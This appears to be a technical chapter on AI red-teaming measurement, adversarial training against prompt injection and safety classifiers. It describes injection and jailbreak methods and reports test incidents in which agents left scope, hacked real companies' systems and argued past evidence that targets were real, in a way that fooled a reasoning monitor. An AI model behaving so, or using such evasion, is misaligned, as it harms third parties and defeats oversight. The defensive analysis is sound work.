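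A product team makes the same mistake if it compares last month's result from single attempts with this month's result from the best of ten attempts. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier version of the argument, concluded that people generally should not compare attack success rates over time. A regression test can be an exception if the team keeps the attacks, number of tries, settings and judge the same.

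The judge can be wrong in ways that an overall accuracy figure hides. Chouldechova and colleagues set this out with a short formula. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. A buyer comparing these results would wrongly conclude that one system is safer.

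The judge's errors matter more after a successful repair, when few attacks still work. Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If 1% of attacks succeed, the measured success rate will be about 6%, and roughly 85% of the flagged attacks will actually have failed. The team could spend weeks on a leak that it had mostly fixed.

Real judges show biases like these. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated judges often mislabelled a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. Judges can also count nonsense replies as successes, which inflates the measured success rate of attacks that work by confusing the model. In Microsoft's tests of ASSERT, language-model judges typically agreed with human reviewers on 80 to 90% of cases, while the humans agreed with each other on about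 90%. That is good enough for sorting results, but not for deciding whether a rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. People should check a sample of verdicts separately for each model and each type of attack. Where the harm is an action, such as sending an email, a log entry is better evidence than any judge's verdict.

Some apparent failures come from badly chosen test requests. The 160 "harmful" requests from Chu and colleagues included one for tips on using adult dating apps. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, they found that only one clearly asked for something the policy forbade, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers harmless requests gets a bad score for doing nothing wrong, and a team that trains it to refuse them will make its product worse.

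A fixed collection of attacks also becomes less useful as the team works on it. Developers see the failures, adjust the filter or the instructions, and run the same attacks again. Eventually, a perfect score may show only that the product blocks those particular attacks. Between the two phases of the LLMail-Inject challenge, the organisers blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks, so replaying those attacks afterwards would have been a very easy test. A team can hide some variants from the people who make the repairs and add new ones from live incidents. The old attacks should stay in the collection to catch regressions, but be scored separately. People who know the defence still need to attack the finished product.

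Tests should also score security and usefulness separately. Microsoft's demonstration of ASSERT used a travel-planning agent that broke its rules in three of five scenarios and refused too much in two. A team that saw only a combined score might make the agent stricter to reduce the violations, which would make it refuse even more. Five scenarios are far too few to estimate either rate, but the example shows that an agent can be both too permissive and too cautious.

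Chouldechova and colleagues add that teams usually cannot correct these mistakes later unless they kept detailed records of each attempt. They also accept that red teaming does not always need to produce a rate, because one convincing example of a leak is enough reason to fix it.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

Testing an agent can do real damage if its tools are connected to the outside world. Four AI developers disclosed such failures in 2026, all in tests run by Irregular, a company they had hired to measure how well their models could hack. These were tests of dangerous capabilities, run on models with reduced safeguards, but the same setup mistakes could happen in a product test.

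Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. Claude models reached the systems of three real organisations, and the two that Anthropic could contact at first had not noticed.

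OpenAI (2026) reported the same misconfiguration in early August, and Meta followed on 5 August. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identified the company's model as Muse Spark 1.1. The News reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating.

Google's case dates from May. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of it at the end of July but decided it did not have to tell the public. The news came out only in September. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Gemini, too, had internet access by mistake. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real, and that Irregular had since changed its testing processes.

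Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second error. Engineers at Irregular invented a company as the target for one exercise, and their background check missed a real internet domain that matched the company's name. Irregular has disabled that exercise and is expanding its manual review of what models do during tests. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, since people keep registering new domains.

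Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints from security experts that Irregular left key questions unanswered, and notes that it did not give the total number of incidents. Without that number, outsiders cannot check the extent of the problem.

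The incidents were hard to spot. Irregular estimates that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were already full of simulated attacks. At a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen logs has less than a 10% chance of finding a case. Anthropic had generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of logs after the tests. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 runs but mistakenly left out a set of logs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in those logs. It widened the search to about 481 million logs and found no other cases as serious.

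Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it changed. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and now requires testers to follow a list of practices:

- Tests run in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and someone verifies the seal before every evaluation.
- Before the first run, the model itself tries to break out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
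- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere.
- The instructions state what is in and out of scope. They say "you should not access the internet" and make no claim that access is impossible.
- A monitor watches the run as it happens, ends it if the model goes out of scope and alerts a person.

The change in wording is sensible, but instructions are weak protection. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they encountered was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real. In reruns of the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, stronger hints that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

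Anthropic also ran its monitors on the logs, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had argued there that its surroundings were simulated. Any automated judge that relies on an agent's own explanation of its actions could fail in the same way.

Some tests need internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed it in a July 2026 exercise so that agents could download tools. Its instructions listed the systems that the agents could attack and several that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute found 19 events in which models went out of scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the exercise began, and the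 institute contained the activity within about an hour. Testers therefore need to write the rules for internet use as carefully as the list of targets, and someone has to monitor the connection from the start.

The email assistant needs a much simpler version of these precautions. Its tests should use an invented mailbox with no real passwords or customer data, and a stand-in for the mail server that records each message without delivering it. Before each session, a script tries to connect to an outside address and cancels the tests if the connection succeeds. The stand-in may not behave exactly like the real server, so before release the team should also run a few tests on the real one, with delivery restricted to mailboxes it owns.

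## Training the model on successful attacks

The email assistant's developer has restricted the sending tool and passed the hostile email to the model provider. The provider can use it for adversarial training, which is further training on attacks paired with the desired behaviour.

### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats five steps:

1. People or automated tools write attacks for many tasks, such as summarising an inbox or comparing prices.
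2. The provider runs the attacks against the model and keeps those that succeed.
3. It pairs each one with the behaviour it wants.
4. It trains the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary tasks.
5. It attacks the retrained model and collects whatever still works.

The desired response to a jailbreak may simply be a refusal. An indirect prompt injection is harder to handle because the model has to ignore the hidden instructions and still finish the user's task. If the assistant refused to summarise any inbox that contained a hostile email, a stranger could disable it with one message.

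The aim is to find the model that does best, on average across tasks, when each task comes with the worst possible attack:

min_θ E_t [ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ, t, a) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), t for a task, and a for an attack from the set A of everything an attacker could write. L is the loss, which is high when the model obeys the attacker or fails the user. E_t is the average over tasks. The attacker chooses a to make L as large as possible, and training changes θ to make that maximum small.

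Nobody can search every possible email, so the provider replaces the maximum with the best attacks its tools found on the tasks it simulated. Those attacks also become outdated quickly, since the worst attack on last month's model may not be the worst on its successor. For this reason, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's work, concludes that training alone cannot make a model truly robust.

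### Copying good answers or rewarding good results

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce recorded responses. An engineer might record what the assistant does with a clean inbox, add a hostile email, and train the model to act as it did before. The method requires a good response for every attack.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the attacked task itself, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a simple score for this:

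reward = U × (1 − H)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and H is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task; otherwise each is 0. An agent that gives up gets the same score of zero as one that leaks the budget figure, and the score does not identify which step went wrong.

He and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With every set of attacks they tried, supervised fine-tuning gave better resistance to new attacks but did more damage to ordinary work. Llama originally completed 40% of ordinary tasks. After training on attacks from one of two existing tools, it completed 15% or 16% with supervised fine-tuning and 26% or 30% with reinforcement learning, depending on the tool. Some of the apparent security may come from this loss of ability, since an agent that finishes few tasks for its user will probably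 finish few for an attacker.

### Gemini 2.5 against old and new attacks

Google trained Gemini 2.5 with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues simulated a varied set of conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private data. Automated attackers then produced thousands of injections that made the model leak the data. To get good responses for supervised fine-tuning, the team added a warning to the prompt against exposing private information, and kept the replies in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Reinforcement learning didn't require these replies.

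When the team replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved tools that were absent from the training, so the improvement seemed to generalize.

The team then let its attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best attack extracted a passport number by sending an email or creating a calendar event. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

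| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP uses a language model to rewrite an attack in several ways, drops the weak versions and develops the best ones. Like Actor Critic, it produces readable text, while Beam Search adds strings of random-looking characters. Gemini 2.5 resisted Beam Search well but was much less resistant to the readable attacks. Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but that average includes a calendar attack that still worked 94.6% of the time.

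Gemini 2.5 is now an old model, and it differed from Gemini 2.0 in much more than this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater general ability made the readable attacks harder to resist, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training. The gap between 18% and 94.6% is still a strong reason not to judge a retrained model by attacks on its predecessor.

### OpenAI's trained attackers

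OpenAI has since put more effort into the attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, then revise it and try again. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

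In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on attacks like these and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also used the findings to improve safeguards outside the model. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

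Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained the successor, GPT-Red, through self-play. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds, the defending models earn one when they resist and finish their tasks, and all of the models learn at the same time. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many different defenders forced it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

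OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of a public contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker types into the chat.

That figure overstates the model's resistance, because the model had trained against the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues also ran a harder test of indirect injection. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on datasets and one entire domain, coding agents, that they had kept out of this training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

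Results from an outside benchmark are less favourable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic, a competitor, published these results, and the test conditions may have suited its own models better. But one would also expect these results if the training had worked best against attacks resembling GPT-Red's.

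### Anthropic's browser agents

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude on injections placed in simulated web pages, rewarding it for recognising them and refusing to comply. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a growing library of attacks from automated tools, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When an attack beats a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses the library to guide the training of later models and their filters.

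Anthropic retired its original browser test after its newest models reached a 0% attack success rate without extra safeguards. On a harder test with attacks from professional red-teamers, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 4.5's 8.0% result from November 2025 is not comparable with these figures because Anthropic has since changed the attacks and several settings.

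The fall from 17.6% to 3.8% is a large improvement on a single test, though Opus 5 also differs from Opus 4.5 in other ways. With all browser safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

The outside benchmark supports the trend. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. However, 15 attempts is not many, and attackers can succeed more often with more tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success rate after 200 attempts of 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

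### More attacks and a weaker defence

Providers often describe their training data by the number of successful attacks it contains. To test whether the tool that finds the most attacks also produces the best defence, He and colleagues compared PISmith and RL-Hammer on 560 simulated tasks. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. The other two, TAP and a genetic search that mutates promising attacks, could each rewrite their text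 over about 250 attempts per task.

The worst-case hijack rate is the share of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. It was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one copy failed 19 of the 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer copy failed 11. If the two copies were equally vulnerable and had faced separate sets of 40 tasks, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. But they faced the same 40, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks only one copy failed. Zorz and colleagues do not give results for individual tasks. If the RL-Hammer copy's 11 failures were all among the other copy's 19, the probability of such a gap by chance would be about 0.8%. With no overlap, it would be about 20%.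 The result would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the RL-Hammer copy failed no more than two tasks that the other copy passed.

The other three comparisons add little, because the two versions differed by only one or two tasks. With reinforcement learning on Llama, the PISmith version lost 11 tasks and the RL-Hammer version lost 10. With supervised fine-tuning, the PISmith version lost eight tasks to RL-Hammer's six on Llama, and five to RL-Hammer's six on Qwen. The two Llama collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so we can't learn much from them about the effect of quantity.

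He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages do not estimate how often an agent would fail in general. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that training on a larger collection of attacks makes a model safer, but it is too small to show that extra attacks do harm.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

He and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the tools kept finding the same few techniques. Reinforcement learning makes a tool more likely to repeat whatever worked. Once a tool has fooled the agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn the same reward by making that claim on the next task.

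Both tools have features that encourage variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's incentive for varied wording shrinks once enough of its attacks succeed. *AutoPI* (2026) finds that most earlier injection tools also optimize for success and leave the variety of techniques to chance. Variety alone is not enough, however. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier OpenAI study, found that simply prompting a model for injections produced varied attacks that worked only 2% of the time.

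To measure the variety of techniques, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent. An algorithm condensed these descriptions into a list of 32 basic techniques. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained a new attack. The score for a list built from RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen levelled off at about 0.20 on ChatInject attacks, and the score for PISmith's list stagnated or declined early in training. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they did not check the scoring model against human judgements, and they accept that there may be other causes.

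### The PIPETTE remedy

He and colleagues' own system, PIPETTE, gives its attacker an extra reward for new techniques:

extra reward = H × (1 − S)

H is 1 if the attack works, and S is the score for how well known techniques explain the attack. The attacker gets almost no extra reward for using a familiar technique and no reward for a strange attack that fails. PIPETTE updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps, so the attacker cannot keep earning the reward for one discovery.

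Qwen3-4B's worst-case hijack rate was 20.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, lower than after the same training on attacks from either older tool. But PIPETTE had also collected the most attacks, 8,299, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the attacks' variety from the effect of their number.

PIPETTE also changes how the defending model learns. Before each action, the model reasons about whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. During training, a further reward applies to each token, which is a word or part of a word. It compares how likely the model would be to write that token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it, and favours tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore it. This gives the model feedback on which parts of its response were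 mistaken, which the all-or-nothing reward cannot do.

The next table shows the share of the 40 tasks on which the adaptive attacks succeeded against the complete system. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier training methods.

| Model and training | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added training | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
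| Qwen3.6-27B, no added training | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as released | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The drop from 37 hijacked tasks to four on GPT-OSS-20B is far too large to be due to chance. But the attackers were fairly weak. Both searches used a small model (4 billion parameters) with standard prompts and no instructions for getting round PIPETTE. An attacker trained against the finished agent might do much better. *PISmith* (2026) reports an average first-attempt success rate of 87% across 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, while the genetic search here hijacked only 12.5% of tasks on this kind of model. The tasks differ, but a hardened model can clearly look much safer against one attacker than another.

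PIPETTE did little harm to the models' performance on ordinary tasks. Of 97 tasks without attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 60 before training and 63 after. The other three models' totals changed by only one task each. During the TAP attack, however, Qwen3.6-27B completed 35 of the 40 user tasks with the training, down from 39 without it.

The comparison with PromptGuard, a classifier that screens what an agent reads, shows why usefulness under attack matters. On Qwen3-4B, ChatInject succeeded slightly less often with PromptGuard (0.24%) than with PIPETTE (1.43%). But the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 58% with PIPETTE, because the classifier discards the whole document or email when it detects an attack. PromptGuard was also less secure on average across five fixed attacks, with a success rate of 10.3% compared with 0.5% for PIPETTE.

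### Waiting for a better model

Adversarial training is expensive for the provider. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. But attacks can be very cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful one against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Users also have to wait for the retrained model. OpenAI's December update shows that a company can replace the model in its own browser without waiting for a new model generation, but the developer of the email assistant does not control when the model she uses is updated. If she built on an open model, she could retrain it herself, as He and colleagues did, but she would need the computing power and staff.

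The developer also depends on the provider's account of the results. She can't learn much from the number of attacks in the training set unless she knows how many techniques they cover. She also can't rule out excessive refusal from a general quality score alone. Google cited Gemini 2.5's high rank on a public chatbot leaderboard as part of its evidence that the model had stayed useful, but that rank is a poor test of whether an assistant still sends the emails its user wants. She should rerun her regression tests on the new model before switching to it.

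A better model leaves less for every other safeguard to catch, so despite these limits she has reason to consider the model as well as the controls she can change today. If 1,000 hostile emails reached the assistant, the other safeguards would have to stop 176 hijacks at the 17.6% rate for Opus 4.5, compared with 38 at the 3.8% rate for Opus 5.

Training a model to resist attacks does not always help as much once other safeguards are in place, because the attacks that still fool the better model may also fool a filter. In Anthropic's November 2025 tests, 42% fewer attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4 without safeguards, but only 30% fewer with them. Google found a smaller gain in the calendar test. With a warning added to the prompt, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. Without the warning, it succeeded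 against Gemini 2.5 94.6% of the time, so most of the protection came from the warning. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, and the warning can interfere with that. The email assistant's developer should adopt the better model when it is available and keep the approval screen.

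## Building classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

The tester also sent the hostile email to the platform's filter team. That team cannot retrain the model or restrict the assistant's sending tool, but it can train a classifier to recognise similar emails before the model acts on them. But because almost all traffic is harmless, even a small error rate can affect far more ordinary users than attackers.

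### From a policy to training data

The team starts by writing a policy, because one hostile email is not enough to define a category. For the email assistant, the policy might forbid "text in an incoming message that tries to direct the assistant". It should list what is allowed just as carefully, including a colleague's request for the budget figure, a newsletter about prompt injection, and a security analyst's report that quotes a real attack.

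Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a filter for chemical weapons in this way. They call the written policy a constitution. Its forbidden list covers obtaining, making and dispersing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. Its allowed list includes school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. It also includes unrelated crimes such as making a fake ID, because this classifier had only one job. The researchers turned the constitution into a classifier in five steps:

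1. A language model trained to help with any request, including harmful ones, wrote questions and answers for every category.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Automated tools translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers added harmless questions from contractors.
5. They trained one classifier to label users' inputs and another to label the model's outputs, and chose a threshold for each.

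Examples from the allowed list improved detection of attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a very lenient threshold to avoid blocking students, and that threshold also lets attacks through. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that the classifier blocked too often, adding them to the allowed list and retraining.

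Successful attacks can also go into the training data, but they need checking. Sharma and colleagues used automated red teaming to produce extra examples for their prototype. Many of the attacks that seemed to work had not produced an answer to the forbidden question, and training on them made the classifier worse, so the researchers kept only attacks whose answers resembled those of an unprotected model. These attacks and the harmless questions added to balance them generally made up less than 2% of the training data. A later version left out both because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories. A red-team finding is probably more useful as a reason to add a category or a new style of rewriting than as a training example.

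### Choosing the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the team decides how high the score must be before the filter acts. Let D(τ) be the share of attacks flagged at threshold τ, and F(τ) the share of harmless requests flagged. A common rule is:

choose τ to maximise D(τ), subject to F(τ) ≤ the highest acceptable false-positive rate

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives for three sets of harmless requests. On real multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

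Half a percent sounds strict, but whether it is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter with 95% detection and a 0.5% false-positive rate flags about 95 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, the share of correct flags is:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

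The same filter looks much better in a test that contains many attacks.

| Share of requests that are attacks | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% |

A second check on the flagged requests can greatly reduce false positives. If it detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, about 90 attacks and 50 harmless requests stay flagged, so about 64% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the platform misses ten attacks instead of five.

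This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, but both may wrongly flag an unusual but harmless request. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the first filter's false alarms, 1,000 harmless requests would still be flagged, and only about 8% of the flags would be correct.

These numbers should determine what happens after a flag. If the platform blocks everything the first filter flags, it turns away about 53 harmless requests for each attack it stops. That may be acceptable when screening for help with chemical weapons, but not when screening for rude emails. With the second check, it blocks roughly one harmless request for every two attacks. The second check also makes human review practical. At two minutes a case, reviewers would need about 170 hours to read everything the first filter flags, but less than five hours to read what remains after the second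 check.

Warnings disrupt harmless users less than blocks do. However, someone attempting a jailbreak learns from a warning which wording to change. Warnings are more useful against indirect prompt injection, where the person who sees them is the victim, but users will soon ignore warnings that are wrong 98% of the time.

### Testing Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's best-known results from 2025 come from different systems. One was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (uncertainty range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were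 at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

The chemical-weapons version had smaller classifiers and a much longer allowed list. The researchers tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks rather than on human attackers. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

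Human attackers did better in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants could see from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have updated them. Even so, the result is a better guide to what determined people can do than the 4.4% from the automated test.

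The developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that making such a weapon takes many steps. They assume that a novice has a 95% chance of completing each step with an unprotected model's help. With the classifiers, the novice gets full help on 60% of steps and partial help, with a 50% chance of success, on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about two in a million.

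The argument is reasonable for long projects, although the calculation does not account for real attackers being able to retry a failed step and ask follow-up questions. The argument does not apply to the email assistant, because an attacker who wants one budget figure needs to succeed only once. Willison's objection is right for most products.

### Inputs, outputs and whole exchanges

An input classifier can stop a request before the model starts to answer, but it has to predict what the answer would be. An output classifier checks the answer itself. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training. The prototype's input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

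Chat products usually display an answer as the model writes it, so an output classifier has to score the text after every token and stop the answer if the score gets too high. In the test of 10,000 jailbreaks, the classifier cut off 117 answers only after they had revealed harmful information. The prototype also had a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier itself was working correctly, so testing it separately would not have revealed the fault.

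*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that attackers later found in this design. Some attacks scatter pieces of a forbidden request among harmless material for the model to reassemble. Others make the model answer in disguised language. For example, an answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent unless the classifier also has the question that gave the phrase its hidden meaning.

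Attackers who use these tricks get less accurate answers from the model. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This cost 50% more to run than the older pair because a larger model had to check every answer. To cut the cost, they had a smaller classifier screen all exchanges first and sent only those it flagged, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. The smaller classifier can have many false positives because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal.

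### Using the model's own activations

The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

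The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, so their errors are closer to independent, as in the base-rate example. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger exchange classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

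The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic flagged for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
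| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system costs less to run. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for better security is weaker than the table suggests. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older pair, red-teamers would still find at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about 15% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. The red-teamers also faced different models, and the questions and bounties changed between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours on the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design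 with the small classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The reduction in false positives also depends on the baseline. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. In the newer study, however, the older design flagged only 0.073% of traffic, so the reduction within that study was about a third. The two intermediate designs flagged less traffic than the final one.

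Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flags. They measured it over a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores requests without acting on them. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, the system would flag 500, and at least 400 of those flags would be wrong, which is still far fewer than 5,000 false alarms.

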